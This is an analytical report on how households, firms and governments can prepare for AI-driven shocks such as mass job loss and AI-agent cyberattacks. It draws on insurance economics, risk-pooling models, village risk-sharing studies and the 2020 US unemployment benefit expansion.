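# Private preparation and collective resilience in severe AI disruption

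## Private and collective protection, and the shocks AI could bring

Households, firms and towns protect themselves against disasters privately, with savings, supplies and backups, and collectively, through shared resources such as unemployment insurance, hospitals, power grids and helpful neighbours. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) adds new dangers: job losses across whole occupations, largely autonomous cyberattacks, epidemics started with AI's help, and a lasting shift of income towards the people who own AI.

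Suppose attackers using AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one) knock out a region's card payments and part of its electricity for ten days. A household could eat stored food and pay in cash, but it could not restart the payment network, and a family member on dialysis would still need a working clinic.

A food wholesaler in the same region can run its cold store on a generator and rebuild its computers from an offline copy. But its customers still can't pay by card, and its drivers still have to get to work. New York's airports had a similar problem with staff travel after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays held up airline staff, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

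The town can open a heated hall, send people to visit those who live alone and decide who gets the diesel first, but it depends on the network operator and the national government to repair the grid.

Private preparation, or hedging, is what the household and the wholesaler do at their own expense to lose less in a shock. It includes saving, storing supplies and buying assets that rise in value when their owner suffers losses elsewhere. Collective resilience is the shared ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to shocks. It comes from public programmes, mutual arrangements, common infrastructure and community ties.

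An individual shock harms a few members of a group and leaves the others able to help, while a shared shock harms most members at once. The same loss can be either, depending on the group. A layoff can be an individual shock for the country but a shared one for the town around the factory. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports that employers announced 15,790 job cuts in Ohio in November 2026, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Across the United States, announced cuts for the year to date had fallen by 41%.

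Exit means withdrawing from shared institutions by moving away, changing one's tax residence, or buying private substitutes and no longer supporting the public ones. A family that buys a generator but keeps paying for the grid has prepared without exiting.

### Four kinds of shock

Of the four dangers, only the cyberattacks had plainly begun by the start of December 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year before (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on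 federal, state agencies*, 2026). In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The same month, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026).

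An intruder can copy files without interrupting electricity or payments. A resilience plan has to cover this kind of theft as well as attacks that cause outages. It also has to cover unintended outages, such as the failure of an AI service that many firms depend on.

AI would cause mass job loss if it put large numbers of people out of work faster than they could find new jobs. The national totals for the United States do not show this. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs that month. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), argues that with net immigration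 near zero, the three-month average of 47,000 new jobs is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Companies blamed AI for 28% of the job cuts they announced in November, roughly 21,000 jobs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These companies included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. An employer's stated reason is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since reorganising around AI sounds better to investors than falling sales.

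Payroll records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had dropped by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job. Both results can be right, because a graduate who misses out on a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. The graduate is worse off, but this is far from mass job loss.

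An AI-aided epidemic would begin with someone using AI to make or improve a dangerous pathogen. No such outbreak is publicly known, but Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weak evidence of the risk, but the possible loss is so large that planners should still consider it.

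The last shock is a large shift of income from workers to the owners of AI. It could happen without a wave of layoffs if most of the gains from AI go to shareholders. Wages alone are not enough to tell whether this shift has started. By Rainey's figures, American hourly pay rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour of work bought less. Ordinary inflation can also cause this. A more direct measure is the share of national income that goes to employees, tracked over several years.

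### What resilience to AI consists of

Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability of societal systems "to resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks ...". Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock. Recovery restores normal service, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. Societal resilience is broader than collective resilience because it includes private measures, such as one company's backups, as well as collective ones, such as a national vaccine stockpile.

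The table gives some of the measures that Bengio and colleagues list.

| Shock | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Monitoring that flags occupations at risk | Unemployment insurance, training partnerships | Reskilling and redevelopment programmes | Lifelong learning |
| Cyberattack | Multi-factor authentication, regular checks for weaknesses | Dividing networks so that an infection stays contained | Restoring systems from offline backups | Incident reporting, incentives for better security |
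| Epidemic | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | International rules on biosecurity |

A firm can take most of the measures in the cyberattack row by itself. A single household can take almost none of those in the epidemic row. It can stay at home, but it cannot screen DNA orders or run a detection network. Job loss falls in between, because a worker can save and retrain but cannot set up an unemployment insurance scheme alone. The income shift has no row of its own. Bengio and colleagues discuss inequality together with the labour market, but their examples there concern skills, digital access, training and unemployment benefits, none of which changes who owns the AI.

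Nobody knows yet how well these measures would work. Current efforts are "uneven and largely untested", according to Bengio and colleagues. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence of how most measures perform against AI risks in particular. The entries on cyberattacks and epidemics come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI.

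Funding is also a problem. Everyone benefits from resilience, so each party has a reason to leave the spending to others, and AI developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centres total $500 billion over four years.

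### Prepare yourself, or build institutions

The main argument for private preparation is speed. Greig reports that Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. No public body can step in that quickly at every firm under attack, so the outcome depends on what the firm has already done. The basic steps are known, and firms can take them without waiting for a new law. Because attackers' new tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets, CISA urges each organisation to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, strengthen its logins and give every account as few permissions as possible.

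Public institutions can also be hit, and people who rely entirely on public systems are exposed if those systems fail. The US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture disclosed breaches within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, although Greig does not attribute each one to AI.

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes a more philosophical version of this argument. He argues that society cannot map the unknown in advance, and that people become resilient through lived experience, individually and together. He does not tell anyone to stock up or save. But if detailed plans for an unfamiliar shock are likely to be wrong, then reserves with many uses, such as private savings, look better than a programme built around one forecast.

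Thierer was writing for a canvass of experts in which most essays leaned toward the opposite view. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the results. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 people to answer questions between December 2025 and February 2026. Some 386 did, and 251 of them wrote at least a sentence or two. Anderson and Rainie sum up the essays as a call for an "institutions-first" agenda, on the grounds that individual grit and adapting after the fact will not be enough.

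Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says individuals cannot realistically find the bias, errors and misuse in complex systems on their own, and need courts, regulators and professional standards to do it. The philosopher of AI James Hutson writes in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* that "if resilience is treated as an individual burden, failure will be widespread." The basic income advocate Scott Santens adds that displaced workers will tend to blame themselves for losses with structural causes, and wants everyone to be guaranteed a minimum income.

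The canvass is much weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Anderson and Rainie state that the sample was not random. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, and those who care most about the subject were presumably the most likely to reply. None of the multiple-choice questions with published results asked respondents to choose between institutions and individual effort, so when Anderson and Rainie report an "institutions-first" view, that is their interpretation of the essays. The nearest question does not show that respondents thought individuals could not cope, since 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI and 45% expected little or no resilience.

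The respondents worried most about the loss of human agency as automated systems come to steer loans, hiring and medical decisions. A court can help a person whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, but because it cannot restart a power station, the case for institutions in an outage or an epidemic needs other evidence.

### Comparing the prepared with the unprepared

Comparing how prepared and unprepared people fared in earlier shocks gives a misleading picture of how much preparation helps, because people who prepare tend to differ from the rest before the shock. They are often richer, healthier and better connected, and each of these advantages helps in a crisis even without preparation.

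A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 1,000 households go through the ten-day outage, half of them rich and half poor, and that private preparation does no good at all. Serious hardship strikes 10% of the rich and 40% of the poor, prepared or not. Now let 80% of the rich and 20% of the poor have prepared. The prepared group then has 400 rich and 100 poor households, and 80 of the 500 suffer hardship, or 16%. The unprepared group has 100 rich and 400 poor, and 170 of the 500 suffer, or 34%. Preparation seems to have cut hardship by more than half, and it did nothing. In general:

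*observed gap = what preparation did for those who prepared + the gap that would have existed anyway*

In the example the first term is zero and the second is 18 percentage points.

Researchers can compare rich with rich and poor with poor, which would remove the whole error here, but this works only for recorded differences. Surveys usually record income, but less often whether a family has a cousin with a spare room. The bias can also run the other way. People with a chronic illness or an unreliable power line may prepare because they are likely to face trouble, which makes preparation look less useful than it is. Studies of collective resilience have the same weakness, since a town with many clubs and volunteers may also be wealthy.

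Better studies compare people whose protection differed for reasons unrelated to their wealth, health or caution. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets, say, help with building up savings, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, recorded or not. In a natural experiment, an accident creates the groups, as when a faulty update disables one supplier's customers but not a rival's. Researchers can also use policy changes. If one state raises unemployment benefits and its neighbour does not, they can compare how workers' circumstances change on each side of the border.

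Fairlie and Wu used the logic of that last design in their study of graduates. Because unemployment among recent graduates is high every summer, they measured how the rate in the summer of 2026 had changed since earlier summers. They then compared that change with the changes among older graduates and among young workers without a degree. A general slowdown would affect all three groups and drop out of the comparison. The method assumes that without AI, unemployment would have changed similarly in all three groups. It would also miss the effect of AI on recent graduates if AI hurt older graduates just as much.

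A trial that gives 500 families an emergency fund measures what the money does for them while shops are open and most of their neighbours are still at work. Even a perfect trial of this kind cannot show what the same money would buy in a shared shock, when everyone in the region needs the same things in the same week.

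## First step: sort the losses by who can bear them

After listing the possible losses, a planner must decide whether the household or firm, an insurer, a local group or the government should bear each one. The choice depends mostly on how large the loss is compared with what the victim owns, and on how many others suffer it at the same time.

### Insure, cushion or prevent

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out three things a person can do about a possible loss. The first is to buy insurance, paying a premium in good years to receive a payout in bad ones. The second is self-insurance, which means using one's own resources, such as savings, stored food or a generator, to make the loss smaller. The third is self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the research by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, still uses these definitions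 of self-insurance and self-protection. For a firm facing cyberattacks, an offline backup is self-insurance and a stronger login is self-protection.

Insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so their relative price matters. Gill and Ilahi (2000), in *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy*, apply Ehrlich and Becker's framework to social policy and explain why insurance suits rare losses and self-insurance suits frequent ones. Suppose a shop self-insures against blackouts by buying a generator, and the last dollar it spends reduces its loss in a blackout by $5. That dollar leaves the shop $1 worse off in a year without a blackout and $4 better off in a year with one, so the shop pays 25 cents for each dollar it moves into the bad year. An insurer that charged only enough to cover its claims would move the same dollar for p/(1−p), where p is the yearly chance of a blackout.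 That is about 1 cent if the chance is 1%, and 25 cents if it is 20%. Insurance is therefore cheaper than the generator when the chance is below 20% and more expensive when it is higher. If the insurer adds 50% to that price for costs and profit, the break-even point drops to about 14%.

Drivers follow the same logic when they pay for small dents themselves and insure against the rare serious crash.

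But insurance only pays money, which can't keep a cold store or a dialysis machine running during a blackout. If people need the service itself and nobody can sell it to them in time, the planner has to rely on generators, stocks and backups, however rare the event.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen people's reasons to protect themselves. Insured people have less to lose, so they may take less care or search less hard for work, which economists call moral hazard. But a lower premium for fitting lightning rods gives a homeowner an extra reason to fit them. Insurance encourages precautions this way only if the insurer can observe them and rewards them. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, think that unlikely in ordinary health insurance, where premiums reflect the risk of the whole community. Gill and Ilahi see the same weakness in public unemployment insurance, though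 they note that governments can charge employers according to their record of layoffs, as the United States does. A group that pays its own members' claims has a stronger reason to prevent losses, but it cannot share its risk with outsiders. *Consumption vs. Production of Insurance* analyses this trade-off for firms.

Gill and Ilahi's main example of self-protection against unemployment is education, because better-educated workers are less likely to be out of work. Education is less reliable protection against AI, which may take over the tasks a worker studied for. Workers also cannot borrow against a degree after losing their jobs.

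### Why pooling works, and where it stops

In risk pooling, many people pay into a common fund that compensates those who suffer a loss. It works because the average loss in a large group is easier to predict than any one member's loss.

Take n people whose losses each have variance σ², a measure of how widely the loss scatters around its mean. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average adds up n individual variances and n(n−1) terms for pairs of people, then divides the sum by n²:

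*variance of the average loss = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)*

As n grows, (1−ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays where it is. However many people join, the variance never falls below ρσ².

Even a small correlation between members' losses makes the average loss vary much more from year to year. Suppose each member has an 8% chance per year of losing $12,500, for an expected loss of $1,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per member, which is roughly how far it is from $1,000 in a typical year.

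| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.0019 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $339 | $370 | $827 |
| 10,000 | $34 | $152 | $759 |
| 1,000,000 | $3 | $148 | $758 |

The middle column is based on data from Hendren (2017), *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, which found that differences between years explained only 0.19% of the variation in job loss among American workers, most of them in their fifties and early sixties. If workers' job losses are correlated only because some years are worse than others, this share equals ρ. A large fund can handle swings of $148 per member with modest reserves, but not swings of $758.

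Nobody knows how correlated job losses would be in a wave of layoffs caused by AI. Hendren's data cover 1992 to 2013, including the deep recession after 2007, but we can't answer the question from them. A technology that does the work of many occupations at once would make jobs that used to disappear at different times disappear together.

### How far neighbours can insure each other

The same limit applies to informal help. Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, studied records from 1975 to 1984 on about 40 households in each of three poor farming villages. If neighbours insured each other fully, each family's consumption would rise and fall with the village average, and its own harvest would make no further difference. The villages suited this test because families planted different crops on different soils and often had bad years at different times.

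Townsend rejected the hypothesis that the villagers were fully insured against individual losses, but they came surprisingly close. In the median estimate, a family whose total income or crop income fell by 100 rupees cut its consumption by about 5 rupees. For the same fall in wages, or in profits from crafts, trade or animals, the cut was about 11 rupees. Loans and gifts seem to have provided much of this protection, while sales of assets and stored grain played a limited part.

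The landless did worse. In the village of Aurepalle, they cut consumption by about 36 rupees for every 100 they lost, compared with 4 for farmers. The gap was much smaller in the other two villages.

These numbers probably make the villages look slightly better at sharing losses than they were. After 1981 the survey recorded far fewer purchases of oil and sugar, and when Townsend used only the years 1976 to 1981, the main estimates for total income rose to between 8 and 14 rupees per 100. The study also provides little evidence about long unemployment. In the two villages with usable records, men were unemployed for less than 1% of the year on average, so hardly anyone needed neighbours' help to get through six months without work. Townsend cites research by John Cochrane in the United States, which found that food consumption grew more slowly in families that had been through a long illness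 or a layoff followed by a long job search.

Family ties seem to help households share losses. In *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of full insurance among Thai households with relatives in the same village. This doesn't prove that those households were fully insured, but planners should worry more about newcomers and people without family nearby.

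When the monsoon fails for everyone, the village average falls, and the villagers cannot insure one another against that loss. They need outside help or reserves from earlier years. Townsend looked for signs that the three villages insured one another and found nothing decisive. Fafchamps and Shrinivas have since designed a test, in *Risk Pooling and Precautionary Saving in Village Economies*, that allows for saving by the group as a whole, which is the only protection against a shared shock that a village can arrange alone.

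In a later article, Townsend argued for judging markets and other institutions by whether together they spread the risks people face. By that standard, a planner should ask how a household would get through a loss before asking which programmes exist. The number of formal schemes may not show how well a town is protected, because family loans may protect people well where schemes are few, and many schemes may all miss the same people.

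### One million workers

Consider a region with one million workers who each earn $50,000 a year. The aim is to give anyone who loses a job half pay for six months, or $12,500.

If everyone self-insures, the workers must set aside $12.5 billion between them. Someone who saves 5% of pay needs five years to save their share. If 8% then lose their jobs, they use $1 billion of the savings and the other $11.5 billion goes unused. A pool could cover the same losses with $1 billion, or $1,000 per worker.

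If 40% lose their jobs, the pool needs $5 billion. Collecting that afterwards from the 600,000 people still employed would take $8,333 from each, a sixth of a year's pay, when many of them fear for their own jobs. Private savings have an advantage here, because a worker with $12,500 in a safe account has it no matter how many neighbours lose their jobs. Savings held as a local house or shares in local companies are less safe, because their value may fall in the same shock.

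The pool can prepare by building reserves, but collecting $5,000 per worker takes ten years at $500 a year, ignoring interest. The shock may come sooner, and a government short of money may spend the fund on something else.

It can also borrow. If it has $1 billion in hand and borrows $4 billion, repaying the loan over ten years costs each worker $400 a year before interest, if all one million go back to work. If the lost jobs never return, the remaining 600,000 workers each pay $667 a year.

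A wider tax base helps most if the shock is regional. If the country has 20 million workers and everyone outside the region keeps their job, the $5 billion costs each person still employed about $255. But if 40% of workers across the whole country lose their jobs, those still employed must each pay $8,333, the same as when the region pays alone. The country is then like a household that no insurer will cover. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends Ehrlich and Becker's analysis to countries in this position and finds that they tend to misallocate their protective spending.

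Adding more wages to the tax base doesn't help in that case, so the base has to include income that doesn't fall when wages do. If AI causes the layoffs, company profits may rise at the same time, and the government can tax them. Workers who can afford shares in AI companies may get some of the same protection privately.

If workers cover the first month from savings, each needs about $2,100, and the cost to the pool in the 40% case falls from $5 billion to about $4.2 billion. With or without those savings, the plan works only if people find work within six months. If AI has permanently lowered the value of their skills, they will still face lower earnings after the six months of half pay end.

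### Why private insurers leave gaps

Many people insure their lives, homes and health, but there is no thriving private market for job-loss insurance. Hendren attributes this to adverse selection, which can make a voluntary market fail because the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

Suppose 90 workers each have a 2% chance of losing their jobs, 10 each have a 30% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. For a policy that pays $10,000, the average expected payout is $480 per worker, so the insurer must charge at least that. The safer workers have an expected payout of only $200. If they will pay at most 60% more than that for peace of mind, their limit is $320, and they won't buy the policy. Only the riskier workers remain, and the minimum price rises to $3,000.

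Hendren found that workers know things an insurer would not. People in one survey estimated their chance of losing their job within 12 months, and their estimates helped predict who did, even after Hendren accounted for industry, occupation, pay and time in the job. In a second survey, households cut food spending by 2.7% one to two years before unemployment, while still employed.

Hendren estimates that workers would pay a markup of between 16% and about 60% over the expected payout. The lowest workable markup for insurers is at least 77% on average, with a best estimate of 336%. Selling only to people with more than five years in the job would raise the 77% floor to 110%, because the few who know they are in danger differ more from the rest. A six-month waiting period would lower the floor to 58%.

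The gap between 60% and 77% is narrow, and the 60% would rise to almost 90% if workers disliked risk more than Hendren assumes. So the case depends mainly on the 336%, which requires stronger assumptions about how survey answers relate to what people believe. Experience in the market also supports it, though. A product called PayCheck Guardian went on sale in 2008 and disappeared in 2009, which industry consultants blamed on adverse selection. Another, IncomeAssure, charged markups above 500% by Hendren's rough calculation.

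Hendren estimates that without public benefits, willingness to pay for private insurance could roughly triple but would still be too low for it to sell. This estimate extrapolates well beyond any benefit cuts that researchers have observed, but it gives little support to the idea that private insurance would replace a public scheme.

A compulsory scheme keeps low-risk workers in the pool, but not all of them. Gill and Ilahi warn that flat contributions give these workers a reason to move into informal jobs.

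Moral hazard is a weaker explanation for the missing market. Hendren argues that an insurer facing only moral hazard could still sell a little cover at a profit, because a small policy barely changes how people behave. Moral hazard still limits how generous the cover can be, and how much unemployment benefits slow the search for work has to be measured.

Correlated claims also raise the price. In the region above, an insurer collecting $1 billion a year would have to find another $4 billion in the worst case. If investors want an extra 8% a year to keep that money available, that would add $320 million, or 32%, to the cost of cover. Hendren does not think this explains the missing market for job-loss insurance, since an insurer could tie its payouts to the national unemployment rate and cover only the individual part of the risk. But if everyone lost their jobs together, there might be nothing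 left to insure at a profit. Cyber insurers face a similar danger when one flaw in widely used software affects thousands of customers at once. In such cases a government can offer a backstop, a promise to cover losses beyond what private parties can bear.

Some people will still decline cover. Ehrlich and Yin report that only 17% of California's homeowners had earthquake insurance and argue that going without can be rational for people who face high premiums and can reduce their losses in other ways.

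Finally, some losses spread. A firm with poor security can infect its customers, and a sick worker can infect colleagues. Suppose a $10,000 security upgrade saves the firm $6,000 and its customers $8,000. The upgrade is worth buying because it saves $14,000 in total, but the firm acting alone will not buy it because it costs more than the firm itself saves. *Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies* shows that people who can contaminate one another invest too little in self-protection when they cannot coordinate, and that deductibles or insurance that covers only losses the holder caused can partly correct this.

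Planners should not expect voluntary contributions to fill the gap. In the experimental auctions Shogren (1990) ran for *The Impact of Self-Protection and Self-Insurance on Individual Response to Risk*, people bid the most to reduce the probability of a loss privately and the least to reduce its size collectively. Laboratory bids are a rough guide to how people would vote or pay in a real emergency, but they suggest that shared stockpiles and relief funds will need compulsory funding.

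### Assigning each loss

These points give the planner a working rule:

1. Start with prevention, and make whoever controls the risk responsible for it. If much of the benefit goes to others, require the precaution or subsidise it.
2. Leave small or frequent losses with the household or firm.
3. Pool large losses that hit few people at a time. Use private insurance if insurers can judge each customer's risk, and a compulsory scheme if they cannot.
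4. Spread shared losses over a wider group that escapes the shock, or over time through reserves and borrowing. This usually means the national government.
5. If money cannot buy the service during the shock, keep supplies or spare capacity close to the people who need it.

The table applies the rule to the dangers from AI. The ratings are judgements, and local facts can change them, for example if a small town's main factory closes.

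| Loss | Correlation | Size for the victim | Private insurability | Spillover to others | Default bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or payments out for a few days | High locally | Small for most, grave for people on medical equipment | Low, and money arrives too late | Low | Household, with public help for those at medical risk |
| One worker's layoff | Low | Large | Very low, because of adverse selection | Low | Compulsory pool, with savings for the first weeks |
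| Mass job loss | High | Large, possibly lasting | Almost none | High, through lost spending and tax revenue | National government, using reserves, borrowing and a wide tax base |
| Cyberattack on one firm | Low to medium | Medium to large | Fair, if the insurer can check security | Medium | Firm for prevention and backups, insurer for the rare large loss |
| Failure of software or an AI service that many firms share | High | Medium to large | Limited | High | Supplier and firms for backups, with a possible government backstop |
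| Long failure of the grid or payment network | High | Very large | Low | Very high | Network operators and national government, with household supplies for the first days |
| AI-aided epidemic | High | Up to loss of life | Low, since money cannot undo the harm | Very high | National government and international bodies, with households limiting contact |
| Lasting shift of income to owners of AI | High among workers | Large and permanent | None once it is under way | Medium | National government through taxes and transfers, with private share ownership for those who can afford it |

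## Protecting income after job loss: savings, benefits and wage insurance

A laid-off worker loses their pay until they find another job, and the new job may pay less than the old one for years.

A worker who earns $50,000 a year, spends $3,600 a month and has $9,000 in savings can get by for two and a half months with no other income. With benefits at half pay, about $2,080 a month, the same savings last almost six months. If the worker then takes a job at $40,000 and stays at that wage for the 15 years before retirement, the lost pay totals $150,000 before interest, far more than an ordinary emergency fund could cover.

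### How long savings last

Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that 37% of respondents to the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2025 could not have covered a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. Some of them would have paid by borrowing or using a credit card. For the worker in the example, $400 is only about two days' pay.

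Having three months' expenses saved is a better measure of readiness for job loss. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2024, 55% of adults said they had that much. The rest probably include many of the people most at risk from AI, because employment in exposed occupations has fallen among young workers, who have had little time to save.

American workers who lose their job may also lose their health insurance. Edwards (2026), a labour economist, calls this the main obstacle to supporting people through long unemployment. Workers can often keep their employer's plan for a while, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. A household that bases its emergency fund on its current spending will therefore save too little.

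One big advantage of savings over benefits is that people can spend them the same day, without waiting for anyone to approve a claim. Savings also work as well for freelancers as for employees.

### What benefits do for spending

Gruber (1997), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, used American survey data on families' food spending from 1968 to 1987. Because benefit rules differed between states and changed over time, he could compare workers whose benefits replaced different shares of their old pay. On average, food spending fell by 6.8% when the head of the household became unemployed. Replacing another 10 percentage points of pay reduced the fall by about 2.7 points. By extrapolation, Gruber estimated that food spending would have fallen by about 22% without any benefits. These figures cover only food, which is one part of a family's budget.

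Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, tracked spending through the bank records of JPMorgan Chase customers. Spending dropped by about 6% when unemployment began, then by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, it dropped by about 12%.

The drop in spending when benefits end is odd, because people know the date months ahead. A household that planned for it would cut back early and save. Most of these households evidently didn't, and Ganong and Noel found that a standard model of rational people who cannot borrow does not fit the pattern. They concluded that paying benefits for longer would do about four times as much to steady spending as raising the weekly amount.

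A worker who has enough savings on the day of the layoff may still spend them too fast, which weakens the case for relying on private savings during long unemployment. One inexpensive remedy is to move the emergency fund into a separate account and draw a fixed amount from it each month.

These studies show how benefits affect the people who receive them, but many unemployed Americans do not receive any. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 finding by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible had not applied. Some did not understand the rules, and others gave up on the application. Unemployment insurance also usually excludes gig workers, the self-employed (about 16.5 million people in 2025) and graduates who have not yet held a job.

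Unemployment benefits also vary by state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, according to Equitable Growth. Planners in these states should expect households to need their savings much sooner than the national rules suggest.

### The American expansion of 2020

When the pandemic closed much of the economy, new weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million. The previous record, from 1982, was 695,000. Congress responded in March 2020 with three temporary programmes. One covered people outside the normal scheme, such as the self-employed, another added weeks of benefits, and the third paid every claimant an extra $600 a week.

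*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the workers' advocacy group National Employment Law Project, reports that the pandemic unemployment programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people, or about $16,000 each. The US Census Bureau estimated that unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong and colleagues, 2024) used bank records and found that the larger benefits raised spending a lot and slowed the return to work only slightly.

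Congress meant the flat $600 weekly supplement to bring the average claimant up to roughly full pay, but it gave low earners far more than that. A worker who had earned $30,000 a year and qualified for regular benefits worth half their pay would have received $888 a week, compared with $577 in the old job. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* that 76% of workers eligible for regular benefits were entitled to more than their lost wages.

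Getting the money to people was harder. Evermore writes that nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020 under the number of claims and the work of adding new programmes. By May, international crime rings were flooding the states with fake applications, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion was lost to fraud, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out.

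The extra $600 expired in July while Congress argued over what should replace it. In August, President Trump announced a substitute of up to $400 a week, part of which the states were supposed to pay. It ran out of money on September 5, when fewer than half the states had it running. In October, states began demanding money back from people who had often done nothing wrong. Several states had asked claimants only once why they were out of work. When the federal government told those states they needed a reason for every week, they counted people who did not answer the new question as overpaid, even if those people had never received the question.

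The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) published the account of a worker in Georgia whose claim was approved by early May but whose payments then stopped without warning. The worker found help in a Facebook group where claimants explained the application system to one another, but the members were all out of work and could hardly lend each other rent money. Claimants with savings or employed relatives must have coped best in the weeks before a payment came through.

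The expansion also reached people unequally across states. According to Equitable Growth, 90% of unemployed workers in California received benefits in 2020, compared with 25% in Florida. Research it cites attributes Florida's low share to the state's short benefit period, which more than 20% of its claimants exhausted that year, compared with 6% nationally.

Evermore concludes that governments should repair the basic system before the next crisis rather than add emergency schemes to it. Her organisation campaigns for such repairs, but events support her conclusion. Congress approved the money within weeks, and the failures came mostly from old software, unclear rules and expiry dates that Congress could not agree to extend. Progress since then has been poor. By her account, Congress halved the funding for improvements in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states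 had already received.

### Whether benefits keep people out of work

Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. There is some evidence that longer benefits keep people out of work longer. In *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, Johnston and Mas (2018) studied Missouri's abrupt 16-week cut to the maximum benefit period in 2011, comparing people who claimed just before and just after the change. For each month of benefits they lost, workers spent about nine fewer days out of work.

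If the same effect held for a much larger change, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would keep the average claimant out of work almost two months longer. That is a serious drawback, but it also means most of the extra benefits would go to people who would have been out of work anyway.

Other estimates are smaller. Equitable Growth cites research on Californian records from 2000 to 2020 that found benefits did little to distort people's willingness to work. In June 2021, 22 states ended all the extra pandemic benefits early. Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, followed people who had been on benefits in April. In the states that ended the programmes, the share receiving benefits fell by 35 percentage points relative to other states, but the share in work rose by only 4.4 points. On average, these people lost $278 a week in benefits,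 gained $14 in earnings and cut their spending by $145.

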